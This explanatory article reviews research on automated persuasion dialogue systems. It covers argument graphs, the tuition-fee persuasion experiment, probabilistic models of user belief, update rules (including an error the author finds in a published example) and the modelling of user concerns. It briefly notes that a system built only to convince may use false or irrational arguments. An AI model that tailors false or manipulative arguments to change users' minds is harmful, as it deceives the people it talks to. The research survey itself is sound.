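# How persuasion dialogue systems choose counterarguments and model the user's beliefs

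## Persuasion dialogues and argument graphs

An automated persuasion system is a computer program that uses arguments in a dialogue with a person, called the user, to change what the user believes or does. *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* (Hunter, 2016) lists possible uses such as getting people to drink less alcohol, finish a course of antibiotics, insulate their homes or vote.

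Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a system of this kind that argued with British users about university tuition fees, which were then £9,000 a year at most universities. The system opens by telling a user who wants to abolish the fees that universities should keep charging them. The user objects that university is becoming too expensive and leaves many students in debt. The system could now reply that a degree is an investment in the student's own future, so students should agree to pay for it. Suppose it could also reply that graduates repay only once they earn enough, or that universities without fee income would have to offer fewer places. A user who doubts that degrees pay off will dismiss the investment argument. Another may care about the number of places but hardly at all about repayment terms. Each reply also leads to different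 objections, and few users will stay long enough to go through them all.

A persuasion dialogue system has to choose its next counterargument based on what it can estimate about the particular user. Hunter calls this requirement selectivity, meaning that a persuader picks the arguments most likely to change the other person's mind instead of presenting every available one. The slides for Hunter's 2016 talk *Computational Persuasion* give the example of a couple choosing a car. The man says they should buy a car because it is a nice red and colour is the only thing to consider. The woman agrees that it is a nice red but rejects the rest. He would do better to say that the car is the most economical and the easiest to drive, if that is what they both want.

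### What counts as a persuasion dialogue

Philosophers of argument classify conversations by the situation that starts them and by what the parties want. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe drew up an influential typology in 1995, and *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) restates it. A persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting points of view, and one party tries to convince the other by argument that a thesis is true. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests between parties who need each other's cooperation, and it aims at a deal. The parties trade concessions, and neither has to show that any statement is true. Walton and Macagno give the example of a wife who offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes. He answers "Why should I?", as though she had put forward a thesis and had to prove it. An inquiry starts from shared ignorance.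 Its participants look for a proof, and they succeed only if they all reach the same conclusion.

Deliberation, in which a group decides what to do, is harder to tell apart from persuasion, because people make much the same remarks in both. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* illustrates the difference with a story about three people choosing a restaurant. In the persuasion version, Harry wants Thai food and argues for it alone. George objects to the distance and the cab fare, Jane asks whether the food is healthy, and Harry wins them over by answering each objection in terms of what the objector cares about. In the deliberation version, nobody has to defend a proposal. The group agrees on what it wants from the evening and chooses an Italian restaurant. On this account, the difference is whose preferences count. A person being persuaded may judge the proposal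 entirely by their own preferences and ignore the persuader's. A system trying to persuade a user can therefore use information about the user's preferences, while its own are irrelevant.

In Walton and Macagno's description of persuasion dialogue, either party may persuade the other, but in a dialogue with an automated system only the user can be persuaded. The designers fix the system's persuasion goal (the statement it is meant to get the user to accept) before the conversation begins, and nothing the user says can change it.

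Persuasion can happen without a dialogue. Hunter's slides class television adverts, political speeches and government messages about recycling as one-directional persuasion, and sales meetings, drug counselling and requests for a pay rise as two-directional. The writer of an advert has to guess the audience's objections in advance, whereas a persuader in a dialogue hears each objection, can answer it, and learns something about the person who raised it.

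### Dung's argument graphs

To answer objections, a system needs a record of which arguments attack which. Most systems in this line of research use the argument graph defined by Dung (1995) in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argument graph is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *R* ⊆ *A* × *A* is the attack relation. If (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, then *x* attacks *y*. Arguments are drawn as points and attacks as arrows. Dung ignores what an argument consists of and represents only its relations to other arguments.

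Four arguments from the tuition-fee debate, with arrows chosen for illustration, make a small graph:

- *g*: Universities should continue charging the fee.
- *d*: University is becoming too expensive and leaves many students in debt, so the fee should go.
- *u*: Fees are unfair, so the fee should go.
- *i*: A degree is an investment in the student's future, so students should agree to pay.

The attacks are *R* = {(*d*, *g*), (*u*, *g*), (*i*, *d*)}. Both objections, *d* and *u*, attack the goal *g*. The investment argument *i* attacks the debt objection *d*, so it defends *g* against *d*. No argument in the graph defends *g* against *u*.

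Dung then defines which arguments can be accepted together. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it. In the example, {*g*, *i*} is conflict-free but not admissible, because *u* attacks *g* and neither member attacks *u*. The two objections {*d*, *u*} are not admissible either, because *i* attacks *d* and neither objection attacks *i*. The set {*u*, *i*} is admissible, since no argument attacks either member.

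An argument graph can have many admissible sets. Dung offers several rules, called semantics, for selecting among them, and each selected set is called an extension. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The grounded extension is more cautious. In a finite graph, one finds it by starting with the arguments that have no attackers, adding every argument that these defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. The two kinds of extension differ in a well-known example, where one argument concludes that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, another concludes that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and each attacks the other. Each argument is a preferred extension by itself, but the grounded extension is empty because both arguments have attackers.

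In the tuition-fee graph, both rules give {*u*, *i*}, which excludes the goal *g*. Suppose the system adds a fifth argument, *f*, which attacks *u* by replying to the charge of unfairness. The procedure then starts with *i* and *f*. Together they defend *g* against both objections, so the procedure adds *g* at the next step and the system has formally won. A program can check this very quickly, even on a large graph.

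### Winning an argument without convincing anyone

This calculation does not take the user into account. Dung's definitions describe a rational agent, who accepts an argument only if it can withstand all the attacks on it. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, point out that a doctor may win an argument in this sense against a patient who smokes, and the patient may still go on smoking. They showed participants two dialogues in five stages and asked at each stage how far they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements related to one another. Some participants saw connections other than the intended ones. Participants also drew on personal knowledge that they might not disclose, and correct new information did not necessarily change their beliefs. Any of these can make the calculation wrong. For example, if the user keeps an objection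 private, the system's graph will lack that attack. Polberg and Hunter describe their study as exploratory and its results as indicative.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, tested whether Dung's semantics, extended to graphs that also record support between arguments, predict what people say. In a questionnaire, 142 people in the United States and Israel read six short conversations and chose the next argument in each from a list of four. In one conversation, a couple disagreed over whether they could afford an SUV. The most popular next argument, with 37% of the choices, was that good car loans are available. This argument was not justified, meaning that it belonged to no extension, because another option, that the interest on such loans will be high, attacks it and has no attacker itself. The other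 three options were all justified, so someone choosing at random would have picked a justified argument 75% of the time, but the respondents did so 63% of the time. Across all six conversations, they picked a justified argument 67.3% of the time on average.

Real conversations gave the theory no more support. Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 64 transcribed telephone calls about capital punishment and trial by jury, and found that fewer than 45% of the arguments the speakers used were justified, about what random selection would produce. In 72 discussions of flu vaccination, students could use only a fixed list of 40 arguments, half of which were justified, and the share of justified arguments they used was below 50%. These experiments measure which arguments people use, not which ones change people's minds, so they are more relevant to predicting the user's next objection than to choosing the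 system's reply.

Other evidence, however, suggests that people can follow the structure of attacks, at least to some extent, when their task is to assess arguments. The technical report of *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) describes an experiment with twelve sets of everyday-language arguments, each built on a different graph for which the various semantics give different results. The grounded semantics and CF2, a later semantics that treats cycles of attacks differently, predicted people's judgements best. Deciding what to think about tuition fees is a different task, because users already have an opinion and don't have to follow the graph.

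Hadoux and colleagues keep Dung's graph as a map of possible replies but drop his semantics, because they want to predict how a user is likely to behave rather than prescribe when a user ought to give in. Their system succeeds if the user reports believing the persuasion goal more after the dialogue than before. In their experiment, many users did not move towards the goal even though the system had answered every objection they raised. Hunter distinguishes how convincing an argument is from how correct it is. For example, the argument that homeopathy must have some basis because it has lasted so long will convince some audiences. A system built only to convince may therefore use false or irrational arguments, which Hunter concedes is potentially a moral and regulatory problem.

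### The parts of a persuasion system

Hadoux and colleagues divide an automated persuasion system into a domain model, a user model and a dialogue engine. The domain model contains the arguments on the topic that the system may use or the user may have in mind. Designers can write these arguments by hand, extract them from texts automatically, or collect them from members of the public. For the topic of tuition fees, the researchers wrote 146 arguments of a sentence or two each, using material from online forums and newspaper articles. From these they built two graphs, one with 106 arguments for abolishing the fees and one with 119 for keeping them. Many arguments appear in both graphs, and those that defend the goal in one typically attack the goal in the other. The system first asked each user for an opinion and then used the graph for the opposite side. The graphs record only attacks,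 not support, and do not distinguish an attack on an argument's premises from an attack on its conclusion.

The user model in this case contains estimates of how strongly the user believes each argument and of what the user cares about. The dialogue engine runs the conversation by enforcing a protocol and applying a strategy. The protocol is the set of public rules about who may make which move and when, and the strategy is the system's method for choosing among the moves the protocol permits.

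A short dialogue in Hunter's 2016 paper shows how a system can use its domain model and user model together. The system suggests an exercise class, but the user says that exercise classes are boring. The system then suggests indoor climbing, a livelier alternative from the domain model, which the user finds too expensive. The system asks whether the user has a job. The user does not, so the system records this in the user model and can offer a climbing course that the local sports centre runs free for unemployed people.

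### How the tuition-fee dialogue proceeds

In the protocol of Hadoux and colleagues the system and the user take turns, and they have different moves. The system makes posit moves: it states one or more arguments from the graph. The user makes menu moves. Under each of the system's arguments the screen lists the arguments in the graph that attack it, leaving out any that have already come up, and the user ticks the ones that apply. For the opening claim the menu offers four objections:

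- fees are unfair;
- university education used to be free, and the country should continue that model;
- university is becoming too expensive and leaves many students in debt;
- fees harm the quality and experience of education.

Two more options appear below the objections, "None apply to me and I agree with the statement" and the same sentence with "disagree". The user must tick at least one objection or exactly one of these two. With this menu, the designers don't have to interpret free text, but users can raise only objections the designers thought of. When a user chooses the "disagree" option, the researchers learn that the graph lacks the user's actual reason.

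The dialogue then runs as follows:

1. The system posits the persuasion goal.
2. The user picks objections from the menu.
3. The system replies, and this time it must answer every objection.
4. The user picks objections to the replies.
5. From here on the system may leave objections unanswered. It may posit at most two arguments to which the graph contains a counterargument, plus any number to which it contains none.

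The last two steps repeat until the system posits nothing, the graph has no objections left, or the user picks only "none apply" options.

Many older protocols pursue one objection to the end before turning to the next. Hadoux and colleagues wanted the system to address objections when the user raises them, partly because a system that takes them one by one has to guess which matters most, and the user may lose patience before it reaches that one. They also let the system skip objections, because answering every one can tire the user. They concede that handling several lines of argument at once could become unnatural with larger graphs.

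Lines of argument multiply quickly in one dialogue that they print in full. The user ticked all four objections to the opening claim, and the system answered with four arguments. The user raised eight objections to those, and the system gave four replies, leaving four objections unanswered. The user then raised three more objections, and the system answered two of them with arguments that ended the exchange. In total, five objections were left unanswered. Under Dung's semantics, if each of the four opening objections had received only one reply, a single unanswered objection to any of those replies would defeat the persuasion goal. Under this protocol, the dialogue succeeds or fails according to what the user believes afterwards.

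Because the system can skip objections, it also has more moves to choose from. Suppose that in the fifth step the user has raised two objections, and the graph holds three replies to each, all of them open to further attack. The system can posit any one of the six replies, any of the fifteen pairs, or nothing, which makes 22 possible moves, most of which lead to a new menu. The protocol permits all 22, so to rank them the strategy needs an estimate of how this user would receive each one.

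## The user's beliefs and how the system updates them

Hadoux and colleagues first estimate a user's beliefs from a survey of other people, then use a rule to predict how a dialogue would change those beliefs.

### Belief as a probability

Their definition comes from the epistemic approach to probabilistic argumentation, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. It starts from sets of arguments. Each set *X* of arguments in the graph stands for one view a person could hold, in which the person accepts the arguments in *X* and no others. A function *P* gives every set a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The belief in an argument *A* is the total probability of all the sets that contain it:

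*P*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*X*), summed over every set *X* that contains *A*

*Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (Potyka, Polberg and Hunter, 2019) gives an example with two unrelated arguments, *A* and *B*. The probability that the person accepts neither is 0.1, only *A* 0.2, only *B* 0.3, and both 0.4. The belief in *A* is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the belief in *B* is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

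A belief above 0.5 means that the person believes the argument to some degree, below 0.5 that they disbelieve it to some degree, and exactly 0.5 that they do neither.

This definition doesn't require beliefs to be consistent with the attacks in the graph. Some researchers add a constraint called coherence, under which the belief in *B* can be at most 1 − *P*(*A*) if *A* attacks *B*. *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs* (Hunter, Polberg and Potyka, 2018) makes such constraints optional, so a system can also represent a user who believes both an argument and its attacker, or disbelieves an argument that has no attackers.

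The number of possible sets of arguments doubles with each new argument. A dialogue with 13 arguments has 8,192 sets, and the larger of the two tuition-fee graphs, with 119 arguments, has more than 10³⁵. Hadoux and colleagues therefore store one number per argument, and call this a probability labelling. This loses information about combinations of arguments. For example, beliefs of 0.6 in *A* and 0.7 in *B* are consistent with any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 that the user accepts both.

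### Belief, awareness and relevance

The model assigns a belief value to every argument in the graph, including arguments the user has never heard. If a user does not know that graduates repay only once they earn enough, the value is best read as a forecast of how strongly they would believe this on hearing it. Awareness matters most for objections. In free conversation, users cannot raise an objection they have never thought of, but the menu in the tuition-fee dialogue may give them new reasons to reject the system's goal.

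Researchers use a different kind of probability when they are unsure which arguments and attacks belong in the graph. In the constellation approach, as Hunter and colleagues explain, each subgraph has a probability of being the real graph. A 50% chance that an argument belongs in the graph is different from a user's belief of 0.5 in that argument.

A user may fully believe that fees pay for better sports facilities but not care about the facilities. The system records what matters to the user as concerns, separately from beliefs.

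### Estimating the beliefs of a new user

When a dialogue begins, the system has not asked the user about individual arguments. It could use the average belief of people who answered a survey, but that average may not describe any of them. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the people accept the argument completely and half reject it completely.

Hadoux and Hunter (2018), in *Learning and Updating User Models for Subpopulations in Persuasive Argumentation*, proposed using beta distributions instead. A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how likely each possible belief is. Two positive parameters, α and β, determine its shape:

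*f*(*x*) = *x*^(α−1) (1 − *x*)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here *x* is a possible belief, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. If both parameters are greater than 1, the curve has a single hump. If both are less than 1, it rises towards 0 and towards 1 and is low in between. The mean μ and the variance ν are

μ = α / (α + β)

ν = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

To fit a curve to survey answers, one calculates the mean and variance of the answers and solves these equations for the parameters:

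α = μ (μ(1 − μ)/ν − 1)

β = (1 − μ) (μ(1 − μ)/ν − 1)

This works if ν is less than μ(1 − μ). In an example from Hadoux and colleagues, six people give the beliefs 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is about 0.617 and the variance about 0.0047, so α is about 30.3 and β about 18.8, which gives a narrow hump around 0.62. If three people had answered 0.1 and three 0.9, the mean would be 0.5 and the variance 0.16. Both parameters would then be about 0.28, and the curve would be high at both ends.

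A single beta distribution cannot have peaks at both ends and another in the middle. The survey answers had this shape for the argument that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it. Hadoux and colleagues therefore add up several beta distributions, each multiplied by a weight, with the weights summing to 1. For this argument they use two:

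*M*(*x*) = 0.15 × Beta(*x*; 0.12, 0.45) + 0.85 × Beta(*x*; 3.41, 3.38)

The component with a weight of 0.85 is a broad hump with a mean of 0.50 and represents people with moderate views. The other has a mean of 0.21 and represents people with extreme views, most of whom reject the argument outright. The whole mixture has a mean of 0.46, and reporting only this mean would hide the group with extreme views.

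Hadoux and colleagues describe each component as a more homogeneous subpopulation. This is only roughly true of the smaller component here, because its curve rises at both ends, so it includes some firm believers along with the firm disbelievers. The system also can't tell from the weights which group a new user belongs to, so it needs other information about the user. Hadoux and colleagues suggest using existing data, such as a medical record.

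### How the researchers surveyed beliefs

Hadoux and colleagues divided their 146 arguments into 13 groups and recruited 80 people through the crowdsourcing website Prolific to rate each group. Participants moved a slider from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in steps of 0.01. A rating of −2.89 corresponds to a belief of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded the answers of people who failed attention checks. An algorithm then chose the number of components in each argument's curve by balancing how well the curve fitted against how complicated it was.

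The instructions asked participants to give a single rating to an argument of the form "X, therefore Y", considering whether they agreed with X, whether they agreed with Y, and whether X justified Y. Someone who accepts that graduates have large debts but denies that this is a reason to abolish fees might therefore give the same rating as someone who thinks the debts are exaggerated, even though a good reply to one would be useless to the other.

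No group contained both an argument and one of its attackers, because the researchers wanted people to judge each argument by itself. The survey therefore cannot show whether people who believe an argument tend to disbelieve its attackers. When the system draws a starting belief for each argument from that argument's own distribution, it may produce a combination of beliefs that few real people hold.

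Eighty answers are enough for a reasonable estimate of an average, but a mixture of two beta distributions has five parameters to fit. A component with a weight of 0.15 represents about 12 of the 80 people.

### The update rule

After a real or simulated dialogue, the system calculates an initial belief, a belief after attack, and a final belief for each argument that came up. Hadoux and colleagues call the final belief the reinstated belief. The system uses the final belief in the persuasion goal to calculate the reward, which measures how good the dialogue was for the system.

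The initial belief, init(*A*), comes from the beta mixture. To get the other two values, the system needs a coefficient that combines the attackers of *A*. The definition writes it as a sum over all sets of attackers, with alternating plus and minus signs, but this simplifies to a product:

*k*(*A*) = (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂) … (1 − *b*ₙ)

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the beliefs in the attackers. With two attackers at 0.6 and 0.7, the coefficient is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. With no attackers, it is 1. Hadoux and colleagues chose this formula because it accounts for both the number of attackers and how strongly the user believes them. An average or a maximum would not reflect the number of attackers, and a sum could exceed 1.

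The rule then has two steps:

1. If the initial belief in at least one attacker is above 0.5, the belief after attack is att(*A*) = init(*A*) × *k*(*A*), with *k* calculated from the attackers' initial beliefs. Otherwise att(*A*) = init(*A*).
2. If *A* has attackers and the final belief in every one of them is 0.5 or less, the final belief is att(*A*) + *k*(*A*) × (1 − att(*A*)), with *k* calculated from the attackers' final beliefs. Otherwise the final belief is att(*A*).

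The first step lowers the belief in an argument that faces a believable objection. The second step restores some of that belief once the dialogue has defeated every objection. The system has to start with the arguments that have no attackers and work back towards the goal, because the final belief in each argument depends on the final beliefs in its attackers.

### An error in the published example

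Hadoux and colleagues illustrate the rule with a chain of three arguments in which *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*. The initial beliefs are 0.8 in *a*, 0.6 in *b* and 0.7 in *c*.

Nothing attacks *c*, so the belief in *c* stays at 0.7. The belief in *b* falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. Since the user still believes *c*, the second step does not apply to *b*, and the final belief in *b* is 0.18. The belief in *a* first falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. Its only attacker, *b*, has ended at 0.18, so the second step applies, and the final belief in *a* is 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.878.

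| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Belief after attack | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Final belief according to the definitions | 0.878 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Final belief as published | 0.71 | 0.426 | 0.7 |

The published value for *b* is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.426, so the researchers restored the belief in *b* even though its attacker was undefeated. The value of 0.71 for *a* follows from this mistake. The 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version contain the same definition and numbers.

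The discrepancy matters because Hadoux and colleagues assume, citing an earlier experiment with people, that a restored belief should be lower than the initial belief. The published 0.71 fits this assumption, but the correct 0.878 does not. Belief in an argument can even rise above its initial value after an objection that the user does not believe. If the initial belief in an argument is 0.7 and its only attacker has a belief of 0.2, the first step changes nothing, but the second raises the belief in the argument to 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.94. In their example, Hadoux and colleagues say that a fourth argument, which has a belief of 0.2, has no effect because the user does not believe it.

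However, the assumption that a restored belief always stays below its starting value is a poor fit for persuasion, because no dialogue could then increase a user's belief in the persuasion goal. For example, a user might start with a belief of 0.2 in the goal of keeping tuition fees, 0.8 in the objection about debt and 0.7 in the reply that a degree is an investment. Under the definitions, belief in the objection ends at 0.24 and belief in the goal at 0.77. The method behind the published numbers gives 0.47 and 0.55. Either way, one good reply turns an opponent of fees into a supporter, which seems very optimistic, given that many users in the experiment did not change their beliefs at all after the system had answered all their objections.

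The rule probably also counts some objections twice. A user may put their belief in the goal at 0.2 because of the debt objection. When the user then ticks this objection on the menu, the rule lowers the belief again, to 0.04, although the user has learned nothing new.

An unanswered objection, on the other hand, has too much influence. If the user believes two objections to the goal and the system defeats only one, the second step does not apply, and belief in the goal stays at the low value the attack gave it. Here the rule of Hadoux and colleagues behaves much like Dung's semantics, which they rejected as a way of predicting people, except that the rule ignores objections the user disbelieves.

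### When only the system argues

The rule is based on an earlier one from Hunter's 2015 paper *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, which studied dialogues in which only the system presents arguments. Because the user never states an objection, the system has to infer from the user model which objections the user probably holds, and answer those. It updates the model after each of its own moves and uses the updated model to choose the next move.

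In this setting, the system updates its model of the user's beliefs by prediction alone. If it wrongly estimates that its first argument convinced the user, nothing the user says will correct the mistake, and the system will base later moves on it. A menu of objections gives the system some evidence, because a user who selects one presumably believes it. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, observed that the field lacked clear formal reasons why an opponent model should help a persuader, and identified situations in which particular ways of updating the model can put the persuader at a disadvantage.

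A simple way to update the full function *P* after the system states *A* is to move a fixed share of the probability of each set without *A* to the same set with *A* added. In the example with two unrelated arguments, moving half raises the belief in *A* from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the belief in *B* at 0.7. The share represents how readily the user accepts what the system says.

### Changing beliefs as little as possible

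Another family of methods starts from what the user reports. If the user says that they now fully believe *A*, the system looks for new beliefs that agree with this statement and differ as little as possible from the old ones. The result depends on how the difference is measured. Potyka and colleagues show that the obvious measure, the sum of squared changes in the probabilities of the sets, gives a strange answer in their example. The sets without *A* have a combined probability of 0.4, which has to go to the sets with *A*. The sum of squares is smallest when this probability is divided equally, adding 0.2 to *A* alone and 0.2 to *A* and *B* together. This lowers the belief in *B* from 0.7 to 0.6, although *B* has nothing to do with *A*.

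They solve this by first minimising the changes to beliefs in single arguments, which keeps *B* at 0.7. They prove that if the constraints also concern only single arguments, a program can work with one number per argument instead of the full function and still get the same beliefs in a reasonable amount of time.

Hunter and colleagues apply a similar method to a dialogue with a smoker called Morgan. The system claims that giving up smoking will be good for Morgan's health. Three objections attack this claim: Morgan will gain weight, anxiety will make Morgan lose weight, and anxiety will interfere with work. The researchers suppose that Morgan is most worried about gaining weight, and express this in a constraint:

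belief in the claim = 1 − 0.6 × (weight gain) − 0.2 × (weight loss) − 0.2 × (work)

Morgan gives beliefs of 0.875 for weight gain, 0 for weight loss and 0.875 for problems at work, so belief in the claim is 0.3. The system then mentions a healthy eating course, and Morgan believes this reply to degree 0.75. A coherence constraint limits belief in the weight-gain objection to 0.25, and belief in the claim rises to 0.675. The system next suggests yoga classes as a cure for anxiety, which Morgan believes only to degree 0.375. This lowers belief in the objection about work to 0.625 and raises belief in the claim to 0.725. Morgan ends up believing the claim while still believing the objection about work, which could not happen under the rule of Hadoux and colleagues.

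The method depends on having the right constraints for the person. Morgan begins the dialogue by stating a belief of 0.125 in the claim, but the researchers' constraints don't allow this belief to go below 0.2. The update therefore strictly has no solution, though their results table shows 0.25. They suggest taking initial constraints from people with similar profiles and acknowledge that these may be wrong for a particular user. They leave the problem of learning and correcting constraints during a dialogue for future work.

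Potyka and colleagues use constraints of this kind to explain a real tuition-fee dialogue in which the system left two of the user's objections unanswered, yet the user's belief in the goal still rose from 0 to 0.19. They assume that the belief in an attacked argument is 1 minus the average belief in its attackers. They also assume that the user starts by fully accepting their own arguments and fully rejecting the system's, and later reports beliefs in four arguments at the ends of the chains. Working back from those four numbers gives a belief of 0.812 in the objection to the goal, and therefore 0.188 in the goal. This works only after correcting one printed constraint, which names the wrong argument. For the same starting beliefs, the rule of Hadoux and colleagues gives a belief of 0 in the goal. But Potyka and colleagues describe their scenario as hypothetical, so the match shows only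 that averaging constraints can reproduce such a change after the fact.

These methods work best for tracking beliefs that users report during the dialogue, but users lose some patience each time they report. To choose a counterargument, the system has to predict what the user will report before it presents the argument.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, tested a method called Persona on the dialogues of 184 people. Persona keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the user and updates it by Bayes' rule as arguments are exchanged. Before updating, it adjusts the probabilities with a weighting function fitted to the individual. This step is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are. Persona tracked people's beliefs better than Hunter's methods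 from 2015 and 2016 in most comparisons. It was developed for systems that explain things to people, so the result concerns how well a system can track a user's beliefs, not whether it can change them.

### Distrustful users and users who harden

Hadoux and colleagues' update rule has no parameter for how much the user trusts the system. The survey participants rated arguments on a page, whereas users hear them from a program that is trying to change their minds. One could represent distrust by lowering the user's belief in everything the system says. In the example with a goal at 0.2 and an objection at 0.8, lowering the belief in the reply from 0.7 to 0.4 changes the final belief in the goal from 0.77 to 0.04. Most of that drop comes when belief in the reply falls from 0.51 to 0.50, which takes the goal from 0.62 to 0.04. Averaging over many starting beliefs drawn from the beta mixtures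 smooths out this jump, but the average is correct for the surveyed population and too high for a distrustful user.

Some users may hold an objection more firmly after the system contradicts it. Under the rule, a reply without attackers that the user believes always weakens the objection it attacks. A reply that the user disbelieves strengthens the objection. In the example, a reply believed at 0.4 raises belief in the objection from 0.8 to 0.92. But belief in the goal ends at 0.04 whether the system gives this reply or says nothing. A system that follows the rule therefore does not account for the risk that contradicting a user will make them hold the objection more firmly, even if silence would have been better.

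The alternatives can represent a user who distrusts the system more easily than one who hardens, meaning one whose belief moves away from what the system argues. In Persona, a low value for one parameter of the weighting function can represent little confidence in the system's arguments. In the redistribution method, the system can move a smaller share of the probability, but even a share of zero only leaves the belief unchanged. Constraints can represent hardening, for example by requiring that belief in an objection rise with the belief that the system is trying to refute it. Hunter, Polberg and Potyka, in *Delegated Updates in Epistemic Graphs for Opponent Modelling*, stress that different people may need different constraints. The system would still have to recognise a user who hardens before contradicting them, and a survey that shows people each argument separately, with no one arguing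 back, cannot identify such users.

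## The user's concerns and preferences

Hadoux and colleagues model both the user's beliefs and the user's concerns. A concern may be something a person wants to keep, such as a student's good health during the exam period, or something they want to bring about, such as doing well in the exams.

### Concerns and beliefs

In one of two examples that separate concerns from beliefs, Hadoux and colleagues describe a health adviser who wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking. The student is reluctant but does not say why. The adviser guesses that the student believes either that quitting will cause anxiety, loss of appetite and too much weight loss, or that it will lead to overeating and weight gain. The student's concerns are the same either way, and only the belief differs. If the adviser thinks the student fears losing weight through anxiety, a good reply is that the programme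 includes free yoga classes, but this would not answer a fear of overeating.

In the other example, a volunteer raising money for a hospital near a university stops a passer-by who is probably a professor. The volunteer can say that donations fund cancer research or that they fund hearing equipment for deaf people. The passer-by would believe both statements equally, but a professor is likely to care more about research, so the volunteer mentions the research.

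An argument can address a concern or raise one. "Cycling will improve your health" and "Cycling will cause you to breathe in a lot of exhaust pollution" are both about health, but the first describes a benefit and the second a harm. *Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) labels both arguments "Health" without recording this difference. The argument graph partly compensates by showing which arguments defend the persuasion goal and which attack it. But a reply that settles a worry about debt would still get the same label as one that mainly reminds the user of it.

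### Values and what matters to the recipient

Concerns resemble the values in an older extension of Dung's graphs, the value-based argumentation framework. As Black and Atkinson (2011) explain in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, each argument in this framework has a value that motivates it, and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. After deleting the failed attacks, one applies Dung's definitions to the remaining graph.

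Suppose the argument "You should cycle to work" promotes fitness and the counterargument "Cycling in the city is dangerous" promotes safety. In a value-based system, the attack fails for someone who ranks fitness above safety, so the proposal stands. A concern-based system would keep the attack in the graph, because the user might still raise it, and would use the user's ranking only to choose a reply. Hadoux and Hunter add that values tend to be ethical principles whereas concerns can be any issue, though they acknowledge that some researchers also use values for general goals.

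Black and Atkinson also show how one party can learn during a conversation what matters to the other. In their setting, deliberation, two software agents look for an action that both can accept. The proposer gives each value a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it thinks that value is to persuade the other agent. In their example, the agents want to do something together on Saturday. The proposer starts with 1 for company, 0.9 for distance, and 0.8 each for variety and money. It suggests a restaurant for the sake of company. The other agent objects that the restaurant is far away, so the proposer lowers company to 0.8. It then suggests a picnic because the spot is nearby. The other agent objects that a picnic would bring no variety, so the proposer lowers distance to 0.7. Finally, it argues that a picnic is cheap. The other agent cares most about money and agrees, so they go on the picnic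 for different reasons.

The size of each reduction depends on what the proposer could still say:

- The standard reduction is 0.1.
- It is 0.2 if the proposer has no unspoken objections to any action. Such an objection could still rule out an alternative that the other agent prefers.
- It is 0.4 if the proposer has no further arguments that appeal to the same value.
- If the proposer has neither, the number drops to 0, because this value can no longer be the one that wins.

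By this rule, distance should have dropped to 0 in the example, since the proposer had no other argument about distance and no unspoken objections, but this would not have changed its next move. Black and Atkinson prove that the agents will reach an agreement if the proposer has correctly identified the winning value, some action would be acceptable to both agents given all their arguments, and the proposer finds this action acceptable at some point in the dialogue.

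Hadoux and colleagues' system instead estimates the user's preferences before the dialogue starts and assumes that they stay the same throughout.

### Tagging the arguments

Hadoux and colleagues wrote a list of concerns about tuition fees by considering who has a stake in the debate. They mention 12 types but list 11: the economy, government finances, employment, student finances, education, student satisfaction, student well-being, university management, the commercialisation of universities, fairness, and society. At least 40 people then read each group of arguments and chose one to three concerns for each argument. The researchers kept a concern for an argument if it received more than half as many votes as the most popular one. For example, if employment was the most popular concern with 20 votes, any other concern needed at least 11.

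Hadoux and Hunter had used the same rule for 51 arguments about cycling in the city. Each person chose one of eight types of concern for each argument. The 18 people whose answers they kept agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The rule can give an argument a combination of tags that no one has in mind. For the argument that cycle lanes create traffic jams, seven people chose time, four chose the environment and four chose the city's economy, so the argument received all three tags. Hadoux and Hunter assume that no participant would see all three concerns in it.

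### Predicting what a new user cares about

Hadoux and colleagues asked 110 British participants to rank the tuition-fee concerns by importance. On average, education came first, student well-being second and government finances last. The participants also took the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which measures openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave their age and sex, and said whether they were students, how many children they had and how many of those children were at school or university.

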